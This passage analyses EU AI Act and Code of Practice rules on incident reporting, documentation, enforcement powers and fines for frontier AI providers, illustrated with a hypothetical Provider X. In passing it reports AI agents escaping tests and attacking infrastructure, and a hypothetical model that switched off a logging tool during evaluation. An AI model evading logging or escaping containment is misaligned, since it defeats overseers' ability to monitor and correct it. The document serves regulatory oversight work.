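A better argument against the exemption is that the Act's rules on systemic risk also cover development. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from a model's development, and under recital 115 a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The Code's first recital also refers to the entire life of a model, including development before release. These texts are hard to reconcile with a blanket exemption for everything before launch. But a recital cannot override an article, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so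 a signatory that hid a serious incident in testing might breach its commitment under the Code without breaching the Act.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take a middle position. They treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and count later versions that the provider develops from that run as the same model. OpenAI reported that one of the internal models that attacked its infrastructure on 19 July belonged to the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different later training. If both came from one pre-training run, the release of Astra would have put that model on the market too. The guidelines do not specify whether an incident from before the release would then become reportable.

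Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act does not cover a model they keep in-house. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it exempts a company's own model from the duties only if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might not qualify. OpenAI's research model is a weaker example, because OpenAI says only a few employees used it, for research.

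The Commission's view is known only at second hand. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This theory appeals to a regulator because the Commission could examine how a company that sells such models manages their risks, rather than only the individual test. But it rests on the duty to assess and mitigate risk, not the duty to report. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal proceedings, and it could win on this theory without settling whether anyone had to report a breach by an unreleased model.

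Under the current texts, the reporting duty probably applies to models already on the market, even when the incident happens in a test, but probably not to a research model that nobody intends to release. This is awkward because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and it tests these with the fewest safeguards. Legislators could fix this by adding one sentence to Article 2(8) that preserves the duty when a test harms someone outside the company. This would not burden research that stays in the laboratory.

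Provider X does not wait to find out whether the Act applies. If one of its unreleased models gets into somebody else's system, X files a first report within five days and states in it that X does not concede that the Act applies. An unnecessary report takes a few days of staff time, while failing to send a necessary one could lead to a fine of up to 3% of X's turnover, or €300 million.

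## Putting together the evidence for the AI Office

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Otherwise, the Office learns how a company is run from its Framework, its Model Report and any other material the Office requests. One objective of the Code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is to enable the Office to assess whether providers that rely on the Code comply with the Act. But the documents that companies send without being asked contain little evidence of whether they meet their organisational duties.

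In the table, "never required" means the Code does not oblige a signatory to produce the evidence at all, but the Commission can still demand documents under the AI Act.

| Duty | Sent without a request | Kept in case the Office asks | Never required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who holds which responsibility (Framework); how the company decided to release a model (Model Report) | Key decisions and the reasons for them | Proof that the roles work, such as a count of the chief risk officer's objections |
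| Resources | The access and resources that evaluators had (Model Report) | Key decisions on staff, money and computing power | Total budget, headcount or share of computing power |
| Risk culture | At most a general description (Framework) | The measures the company has taken | Staff surveys or figures on internal reports |
| Security | Security Goal, measures, alternatives to listed measures, and any outside reviews (Model Report) | Processes and key decisions | An outside review, if the company has enough expertise of its own |
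| Serious incidents | Initial, intermediate and final reports | All information gathered on the incident | Separate reports of near misses |

### What a signatory sends

Measure 1.4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted copies of their Framework and every update to it, within five business days of confirming each. A Framework is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own rules require. The company therefore chooses whose approval starts the five-day period, and it must explain in the Framework how it decides that an update is confirmed.

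A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If Provider X plans to release a model on 1 October 2026 and confirms its first Framework on the last permitted day, 17 September, the AI Office may not receive it until 24 September, a week before the release.

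The Model Report is due by the day of release. Most of it concerns the model, but Measures 7.2 to 7.4 also require some evidence about the organisation:

- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or others, such as governments, influenced the decision;
- the access and other resources that its own and outside evaluators had;
- the Security Goal, the measures that serve it, and the justification for any alternative to a listed measure;
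- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons why no outside evaluator took part.

A signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report straight away. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, so only the first of the four items above has to arrive on time. If X used the full delay, the Office would receive its Security Goal and the details of its evaluators' resources on 22 October, three weeks after launch.

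The Code requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results itself. The Office can also ask for more. The Code has no equivalent requirement for the organisational duties, so a company does not have to submit, for example, the minutes of five randomly chosen risk committee meetings.

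### Why budgets and culture hardly appear

Measures 8.2 and 8.3, on resources and risk culture, do not require signatories to report anything. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe all their safety and security mitigations in the Model Report, but it has no similar requirement for governance mitigations, the category to which Commitment 8 belongs.

The Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility and give a "high-level description" of its processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. In notes to its sample Framework, METR interprets the second requirement as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which would leave out resources, culture and incident reporting. The glossary supports a wider reading, because it counts governance as part of mitigation. The wider reading is better, but it changes little in practice. X could satisfy it by writing that the supervisory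 board reviews the safety budget twice a year and that staff can raise concerns anonymously, without telling the Office the size of the budget or the number of concerns raised.

Evaluators' resources are the exception. If X's loss-of-control team had only 11 days to test a model, X has to disclose that in the Model Report, but it does not have to disclose that its safety teams received 6% of research computing power instead of the budgeted 8%.

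In its FAQ, the European Commission says that signatories enjoy more trust because they are transparent about the measures they take. That reasoning holds for security and model testing, but not for budgets and culture, where a signatory can send the AI Office almost nothing. A company that refuses to sign might even send more, because if it follows the Commission's suggestion and compares its measures with the Code's one by one, it has to write something under Measures 8.2 (resources) and 8.3 (risk culture).

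### The yearly Framework assessment

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the company's adherence to it. A company that releases three models a year could read this as three yearly deadlines. Because one Framework covers all its models, X does one assessment a year, counted from its earliest release.

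The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company assesses whether its processes and measures suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must list every time since the last assessment that it did not follow its Framework, explain why, and identify what it must do to keep following it. If this points to a risk of further lapses, the company must draw up a plan to prevent them.

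The Code does not require a signatory to send this assessment to the AI Office, since the notification duty in Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have given the Office an unredacted copy of each adequacy assessment within five business days (Measure 19.3). In the final chapter, the Office must request the assessment under Measure 10.1, as a record of the signatory's risk management.

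The Office learns of some findings indirectly. If X concludes that its Framework is inadequate, it has to update the Framework and send the Office the new version, with a changelog that describes how and why it changed. A finding that X broke its own rules may not lead to such an update. Suppose X promises in its Framework that two people will attend every maintenance session on the servers that hold its model weights, and the logs show that in 3 of 60 sessions one technician worked alone because a colleague was ill. In its assessment, X lists the three sessions, gives the reason and adds a plan to postpone sessions if the second person is missing. The promise was sound, so X does not change the Framework. X would have to update the Model Report only if the lapses materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and three such sessions probably do not.

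This part of the assessment may be the most informative organisational document that the Code requires, because the company has to record and explain its own failures. Sending it to the Office automatically would spare the Office from guessing when to ask for it. One argument for keeping it internal is that staff may list fewer failures if they know a regulator will read the list. But automatic submission would make them only slightly less candid, because the Office can already request the assessment at any time and careful staff will write with that in mind.

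### What a signatory keeps, and for how long

Measure 10.1 covers two groups of records. The first describes in detail the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The second documents the company's processes, measures and key decisions in managing systemic risk, and its justifications for the methods it relies on. Nearly all organisational evidence belongs to the second group.

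Signatories must retain "documentation" for at least ten years after the model's release. This rule directly follows the list of technical records and comes before the paragraph on key decisions, which states no period. On a strict reading, X could delete the minutes of a release decision after two years but would have to keep the test results for ten. That would make little sense, because the minutes are meant to prove adherence whenever the Office asks, and questions about a release may arise years later. X therefore keeps both kinds of record for at least ten years.

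| Record | Minimum under the Code | X keeps it until |
|---|---|---|
| Technical description, evaluations and safety mitigations of the model released on 1 October 2026 | Ten years after release | 1 October 2036 |
| Minutes and reasons for releasing it | No clear period | 1 October 2036 |
| Final report of 11 June 2027 on the hospital attack | Five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later | 11 June 2032 |

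The five-year rule for incidents is a clear improvement on the second draft, which had only 12 months.

A signatory need not store the second group in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. This is sensible because minutes, emails and test logs are normally kept in different systems. But the signatory can only compile records that someone made at the time of the events.

### What the public gets to see

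Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory makes the initial judgement of whether publication is necessary. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed, or a Framework summary if all its models meet that condition.

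A published summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and the safety and security mitigations in general terms. The measure does not list what a summary of the Framework must include, so a company could leave out who has the power to stop a launch. The second draft would have required every signatory to publish its Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents such as model cards, with redactions.

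Signatories have published more about some duties than others. OpenAI and Anthropic name the people or bodies responsible for decisions or oversight, but published figures on resources are rare, and survey results on risk culture appear to be missing.

Broader reviews of company policies reach similar conclusions, though they date from late 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, a group that differs from the Code's signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 such documents on 65 weighted criteria in four areas, one of which was risk governance. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, it found that many commitments were too vague for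 a reader to predict what the company would do or to determine later whether it had kept them.

Published promises are also weak evidence of practice. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights.

### The performance indicators that disappeared

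The second draft listed "potential key performance indicators" under many of its commitments. These were concrete signs that a company had met a commitment, and they would have given the AI Office more to compare. The drafters called them preliminary and invited comments.

| Indicator in the second draft | What the final chapter has instead |
|---|---|
| A chief risk officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed team | An example in the arrangement that earns the presumption of fulfilment |
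| Board members responsible for oversight see at least everything the company documents for the AI Office | "Access to information and knowledge" as one of the resources to allocate |
| Framework assessments every six months, with a positive result | One assessment a year, with no required result |
| A positive assessment by an outside auditor | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| A Framework as rigorous as those of providers with similar risks | A Framework that is at least state of the art |
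| Records of how long the company took to answer and act on a whistleblower's concern | Appropriate action on internal reports, as an example of a healthy culture |
| Publication of an updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the Office | A summary, if necessary, with no deadline |

In March 2025 the drafters announced in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had removed the indicators, would not include any in the final version, and had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They did not explain the decision further, but their other statements suggest some reasons. They wanted a simpler text, and they had warned in both drafts against unnecessary proxy metrics and rules that companies could circumvent. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Chairs stress the need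 to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves.

A group of model providers had also objected in a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, calling the commitment on responsibility and its indicators "overly prescriptive and cumbersome". They argued that the Code should not dictate reporting lines or audit functions. They wanted to drop the Framework assessments, or at least reduce them to one a year, and to remove the indicators on outside auditors and comparison with other providers. They also asked the drafters to delete the commitment on documentation, which survives in a looser form as Commitment 10. The providers got much of what they asked for, though the paper does not prove that their lobbying caused the change.

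Some of the indicators' content survived the change. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that the drafters moved some of the copyright indicators into the measures. techUK (2025), a British trade association, accordingly describes the change as the loss of indicators "as a standalone element". The reference to a chief risk officer in the table also moved into Measure 8.1.

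The case for dropping the indicators is strongest where they demanded a good result. If a company needs a positive assessment to meet the indicator, it has an incentive to choose a lenient assessor and ask easy questions. An indicator that requires a chief risk officer also favours one type of company structure over others that might work as well. Because there are so few providers, the AI Office can read every company's file, so it needs standard measures less than a regulator of thousands of firms does.

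These objections do not apply to indicators that required only a fact. The number of days a company took to act on an employee's concern is useful even without a target, because the Office could compare it between companies and from year to year. It cannot do that with a paragraph about commitment to openness. The rule on board members was also valuable, because without it the AI Office may ask X for a document that X's own risk committee has never seen.

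The drafters also dropped the extra reporting they had announced in exchange for removing the indicators. The third draft committed signatories to notify the Office regularly of how they were implementing the Code and to offer interviews on request, citing Article 56(5) of the AI Act as a reason for regular reporting on implementation and outcomes. The final chapter contains neither commitment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, had already complained that the third draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements". The Office could recover some of the lost information with a voluntary template that asks for a few plain figures, as the Commission has done for the details of serious incidents.

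### One release decision at Provider X

X released a model on 1 October 2026, two weeks later than planned. Its Model Report contains this passage on how it made the decision:

> On 10 September, the risk committee of the supervisory board postponed the launch after the chief risk officer objected to the length of the loss-of-control evaluation. The committee approved the release on 28 September.

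On 1 March 2027 the AI Office asks X for the records behind those two sentences. X's board secretary finds them in two days, because the minutes refer to each document by number.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Email from the loss-of-control team to the head of research | Request for nine more business days, because the longest test runs have not finished |
| 2 September | Reply from the head of research | Refusal, because the launch is due on 15 September and the shorter runs raised no concern |
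| 8 September | Chief risk officer's sign-off form, with the resource record attached | Refusal to sign: 11 days are too few for a new kind of test |
| 10 September | Minutes of the risk committee | Both arguments, and a decision by two votes to one to postpone the launch and grant the nine days |
| 24 September | Test report | In 3 of 200 long runs, the model switched off a logging tool |
| 28 September | Minutes of the risk committee | Approval, after engineers locked the logs and a weekend rerun found no further cases |

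The file is convincing mainly because its entries were written before anyone knew how events would turn out. When the chief risk officer refused to sign, nobody had seen the model tamper with a log. The file records who objected, when, why and what happened as a result, including a change to the product. It also includes details X would rather not show, such as a head of research who put the launch date first and a committee member who voted to go ahead. A company inventing a record would probably have left those out.

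Suppose instead that X had kept no minutes and sent a memo dated 12 March 2027:

> The release followed X's established governance process. All relevant stakeholders reviewed the results of a comprehensive evaluation programme and carefully considered a range of views on timing. Management concluded that the systemic risks were acceptable and the release could proceed.

Every sentence in this memo may be true, but it would read the same if the risk committee had never met. It names nobody and describes a refusal to sign as "a range of views on timing". It was written after the model had been on sale for five months, by people who knew both the result and the reason for the question.

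Measure 10.1 lets X compile scattered records on request, but X could not use this to defend the memo. The measure also requires X to keep track of key decisions, and whether to release a model is plainly one of them. The Code does not prescribe minutes, so a dated email or an entry in a decision log would do. If X has nothing from September, its best course is to admit this. It can send an account clearly labelled as a reconstruction, stating who wrote it and what they relied on, and attach the calendar entries, emails and test logs that survive. It should then list the missing minutes as a lapse in its next Framework assessment.

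Lawyers may advise against keeping the stronger file, because each document in it could help the Commission build a case. Directors who expect a regulator to read the minutes may also raise their doubts only outside the meeting. X limits this by recording arguments and decisions but not who said what. The exception is the chief risk officer's form, which X requires after every refusal to sign, so filling it in does not look like a personal attack on the head of research.

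Even the strong file does not show that the person who asked for nine more days then lost the lead role on the next project. X learned this only through its voluntary staff survey.

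## How the AI Office can judge the evidence

If an evaluator at X lost the lead on a project after asking for more testing days, the AI Office would find out only if someone inside the company told it or if it asked a question that brought this out. The AI Act gives the Commission powers to hear from insiders and to question the company, and the Office exercises them. No other authority can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

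### The Commission's powers in order

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor compliance with the Act and adherence to the Code; receive complaints | At any time |
| 90 | Act on an alert from the Scientific Panel | When the panel suspects a serious risk from a model |
| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
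| 93 | Request corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | When a provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently |

Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, complain to the AI Office. The software firm that sells a recruitment tool based on X's model could therefore complain about X, but the hospital group that criminals attacked with X's agent could not, because it builds nothing on the model. Koivula and Koch describe an indirect route, in which anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority, and the authority can ask the Commission to use its powers if that helps the authority do its own job. It is unsettled whether such a complaint can concern a model or only an AI system. X's own staff can use the whistleblower tool, and the Commission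 has promised to treat what arrives through these channels as confidential, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Its members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach (European Commission). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also seek information through a rapporteur if a third of its members agree, according to the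 Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Alerts are better suited to reporting a dangerous model than a badly run company. Missing meeting minutes at X would not be grounds for an alert. But if panel members learned that X had spent only 11 days testing a model for loss of control, they might conclude that nobody knows how risky the model is and ask for more information.

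Article 91 gives the Commission its most useful power for checking the organisational duties. The Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which can include minutes, staff surveys and records of computing power. It does not need to suspect a breach first, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request.

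Under Article 92, the Commission or experts it appoints can test the model. The results can show how good the company's own testing was, though not who attended a meeting. X reported that its model switched off a logging tool in 3 of 200 long runs, and that it found no further cases when it reran the test after the repair. If the Office saw the same behaviour in 20 of 200 runs of the repaired model, it would have good reason to ask how many days and people X had assigned to the rerun.

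Article 93 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It does not extend this power to Article 55, the basis for the duties in this chapter. The Commission can request measures against systemic risk, but only after a model evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or withdraw the model, but that is drastic if the fault is a weak risk committee. The structured dialogue that may precede a request under Article 93 is a better route for organisational faults. If X offered to give its chief risk officer a veto over releases, the Commission could make that commitment binding and close the matter.

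### The largest fine for Provider X

Article 101 sets one ceiling for fines, 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For X, with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million, 20 times the fixed amount. The fixed amount is the ceiling only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined €15 million, three quarters of its sales.

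Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that fail to answer requests or refuse access to a model, which would make X's maximum €100 million. This lower ceiling appears to be a mistake. It resembles the Article 99 ceiling for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, applies the 3% ceiling to all four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes the Digital Omnibus changes of July 2026, also gives the 3% ceiling.

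The Code is not part of the Act, so the Commission cannot fine X for a poor risk culture alone. It would have to show that the culture left systemic risks unmitigated, in breach of Article 55, and that X was at least negligent. Proving that X gave a misleading answer would be much easier. If X falsely claimed that its risk committee had met before a launch, it could face the full €300 million fine even if the model turned out to be harmless.

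This ground seems to cover only information that a company gives in answer to a request, so it might not cover a false sentence in a Model Report, which X sends without being asked. The Office can easily close that gap by asking X, under Article 91, to confirm the sentences the Office intends to rely on.

When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments a company made under a code of practice. This is the legal basis for the smaller fines that signatories expect. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

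### Access to models and the company's rights

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the Commission's detailed procedures, came into force eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. It gives the Commission deeper access to models than many outside evaluators get. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for everything that the company's own employees have. It can set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot comply by providing access too slow for serious testing, and it can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

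The last rule matters because, if X could see which questions the evaluators put to its model, it could prepare explanations or patch the weaknesses before the evaluators wrote them up.

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers and staff, and any contracts with providers in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably unavoidable because the people who know how to test frontier models have often done so for the companies that build them. X can object to an expert in writing.

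In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must first provisionally find that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If a whistleblower sent the Office proof a week before launch that X had hidden a dangerous test result, this would be the only power fast enough to help.

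Before it can fine X, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. X can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore evidence that arrives late. A company that had to reconstruct its decisions from memory would struggle to meet the deadline. A dated file of those decisions would leave it more time to prepare its argument.

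X can also see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may read the documents unredacted, while its employees normally see redacted versions. This access could expose a whistleblower whose emails are in the file. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to its author would outweigh X's need for it in its defence, and a whistleblower still employed at X would be an obvious case.

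The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Some steps, such as a request for information, restart that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If the final report on the hospital attack, which X files on 11 June 2027, is misleading, X could be fined as late as June 2037, or later if the case goes to court. The Code allows X to delete the underlying records in June 2032, but X would be wise to keep its incident files for ten years, like its other records.

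### No inspections for models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models let it obtain documents, answers and access to the model. Neither Articles 88 to 94 nor the implementing regulation allows the Office to enter X's premises, search its files or question its staff, including the loss-of-control team. The closest power to an inspection is access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. Experts could use that access to check whether the speed limit on X's gateway works, as long as the check serves the evaluation of the model.

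The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission investigative powers that the AI Act lacks. The Commission can enter a large platform's offices, copy records, seal rooms, and require staff to explain how algorithms and internal systems work. It can also interview anyone who agrees. DSA fines can reach 6% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a platform of X's size.

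The Omnibus only partly extended these powers to AI. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections among the Office's new powers, alongside binding commitments and periodic penalty payments, but these come with the Office's larger role in supervising AI systems. In the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the sentence on "remote or on-site inspections" directly follows one about AI systems within the Office's remit, and limits inspections to tasks "under this Section". The Act covers AI systems and providers of general-purpose models in different sections. The best reading is therefore that the Office can now inspect X over its chatbot, which is an AI system built on X's own model, but not over the model.

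The same people may run both. An inspector who asks how the chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine could come across the email in which the head of research refused nine more days of testing. It is unclear whether the Office could use that email in a case about the model, and X's lawyers would contest it. The Office could avoid the dispute by requesting the email again under Article 91, now that it knows the email exists.

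The lack of interviews matters most for responsibility and culture, where documents are the weakest evidence. The third draft of the Code would have had signatories offer interviews on request. Until legislators or a new version of the Code restore a similar provision, the Office can only invite X's staff to talk or wait for them to come forward.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office gained the power to send them. Mätzler's firm represents providers and so saw the requests at first hand. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk were asked extra questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but may not answer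 it falsely. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so a company that relied on one would be taking a risk.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests, on the word of Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, who did not name the recipients. An English account, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), lists the topics:

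- protection of models and buildings, including against theft by other AI systems;
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what companies do with their recommendations;
- how companies monitor a model's use after release.

More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Some developers of advanced models received no security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. By 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported dozens of recipients and quoted Virkkunen as ready to do everything needed to make companies comply.

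The October requests were narrower and followed the escapes of AI agents from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the Office found them insufficient. On 9 October Virkkunen addressed a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss of control, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that day that Brussels was demanding information from the two companies. Virkkunen also urged developers to release new models only after successful safety tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

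On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's only comment, according to Stanciuc, was that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The questions cover the five duties unevenly. Many concern security and incidents, and the one about outside evaluators touches on resources, but no published account mentions a question about who is responsible for systemic risk, how much money the work gets, or whether staff feel able to object. The October question about changed practices comes closest, since an honest answer would have to explain who missed the earlier warnings and what happened to that person's role. Starting with security is reasonable after a summer of break-ins, but a request would add most on these other duties because companies volunteer the least information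 about them.

DSA enforcement gives an idea of how long proceedings could take. The DSA's main duties for large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X (no relation to Provider X). Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after its case began. At the same speed, proceedings opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028. By then, a company that releases a major model every 110 days would have released six or seven more.

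### Judging the five duties

The Office needs three things for each duty: a request the company cannot satisfy with general statements, a second source, and an idea of what would count as a failure. The table sets out a suggested method. The Commission has not published one.

| Duty | What to ask for | What to compare it with | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Sign-off forms and risk committee papers for releases that the Office picks | Original file dates; whistleblowers; the decision as described in the Model Report | The chief risk officer saw the test results only after the decision |
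| Resources | Days, staff and computing power for each evaluation, and refused requests | Data centre logs; outside evaluators' own accounts; other providers | Only the launch date explains why a test was short |
| Risk culture | Survey results by team, exit agreements, the log of internal reports | Whistleblowers; the later careers of people who objected | Retaliation, or a repeated concern that nobody answered |
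| Security | Full red-team reports and logs of access to the weights | Outside reviewers; a technical check of the hosting infrastructure | The company knew of a route to the weights within its Security Goal and left it open |
| Serious incidents | Internal logs with the date of each discovery | Victims, the press, researchers, reports to other regulators | An incident is missing, or the company knew earlier than it reported |

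When judging evidence about responsibility, the Office should choose the examples itself, because a company that picks its own will send its best one. The Office could name three releases and ask for everything the risk committee received before each. It should ask for the original files, because their dates would show that X wrote its memo about a September 2026 decision in March 2027.

Sampling works less well for security logs. In X's case, one technician had worked alone in 3 of 60 maintenance sessions that required two people. If the Office checked ten sessions at random, it would have a 43% chance of finding at least one of the three. Since the logs are electronic, it can ask for all 60 and check them with a program. The Office would still have to judge the result. If X had found the three lapses and listed them in its yearly assessment, they would show that the control mostly works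 and that X's audit can detect failures. Leaving them out of the assessment would be more worrying than the lapses themselves.

Only the AI Office can ask every provider the same question about resources and compare the answers. Suppose six companies reported 24, 22, 21, 20, 18 and 11 business days for their loss-of-control tests (invented figures). The Office would have reason to ask the sixth for an explanation, but the low figure would not prove a breach, because the company might have better automated tools. The comparison would not reveal a problem if all six cut their tests to eight days under commercial pressure, so the Code's figure of 20 days is a more useful benchmark than an average.

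Comparison would also help the companies, which have to keep up with "best practice" and the "state of the art" but cannot see much of what others do. The Office could publish anonymous ranges, such as the lowest and highest number of days for each type of test. With so few providers, it would have to take care that readers could not identify the companies.

To judge risk culture, the Office has to rely on documents and on people who come forward, because it cannot sit in on meetings and interview managers as bank supervisors do. Both sources are one-sided. A survey can be manipulated, and a whistleblower may be mistaken or have a grievance. The evidence is much better when the documents and the people agree.

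Suppose a member of X's loss-of-control team reports through the whistleblower tool that a colleague lost the lead on a project after asking for more testing days. If the Office asked X about that colleague by name, X might work out who had sent the report. The Office could instead ask for a list of everyone who had objected to a test plan in the past two years, with each person's role before and after the objection. If one of 30 objectors had lost a role, it could be chance, but eight would be hard to explain that way. X would then have to account for the pattern without learning who had sent the report.

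The Office should count it as a failure if a company gets a bad survey result and does nothing, or changes the question the next year so that the score improves. It should not count the bad result itself as a failure, or companies will stop running surveys.

Outside evidence is best for the duty to report incidents, because incidents usually have a victim. The reliable dates in the Medicare case came from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, not from OpenAI. The Office can ask victims and foreign regulators for their records, though it cannot compel them to hand them over. It can also ask every provider to search its old test runs for contact with outside systems. Anthropic did this in two days, so a company could hardly call the request disproportionate.

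The Office cannot reduce this evidence to a single verdict of "compliant", because a company can have excellent security and a frightened testing team. It can establish whether the company's account matches somebody else's and, where it doesn't, how the company explains the difference.

### Ratings and reviews by outsiders

The best-known public rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The panel based its grades on published material and an optional questionnaire for the companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is at least as capable as humans.

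The index is useful for finding what is missing. Anyone can check whether a company lacks a whistleblower policy or released a model without a safety report. The grades are weaker evidence because they favour companies that publish a lot and depend on the views of a handful of experts. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation, which doesn't make the grades wrong but makes them easier for companies to dismiss. Most importantly, the panel could not see whether companies follow their published policies.

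*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), is more systematic. It scored 12 companies' published frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best element from each of its rivals' frameworks would still have reached only 52%. A signatory could therefore match the best practice in its industry on every point and still fall well short of what the raters consider good. This is a reason for the Office to read "state of the art" as wider than the practices of 5 to 15 companies, which the glossary permits because it also refers to relevant research.

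But this study, too, rated documents. A company could improve its score in an afternoon by rewriting its framework.

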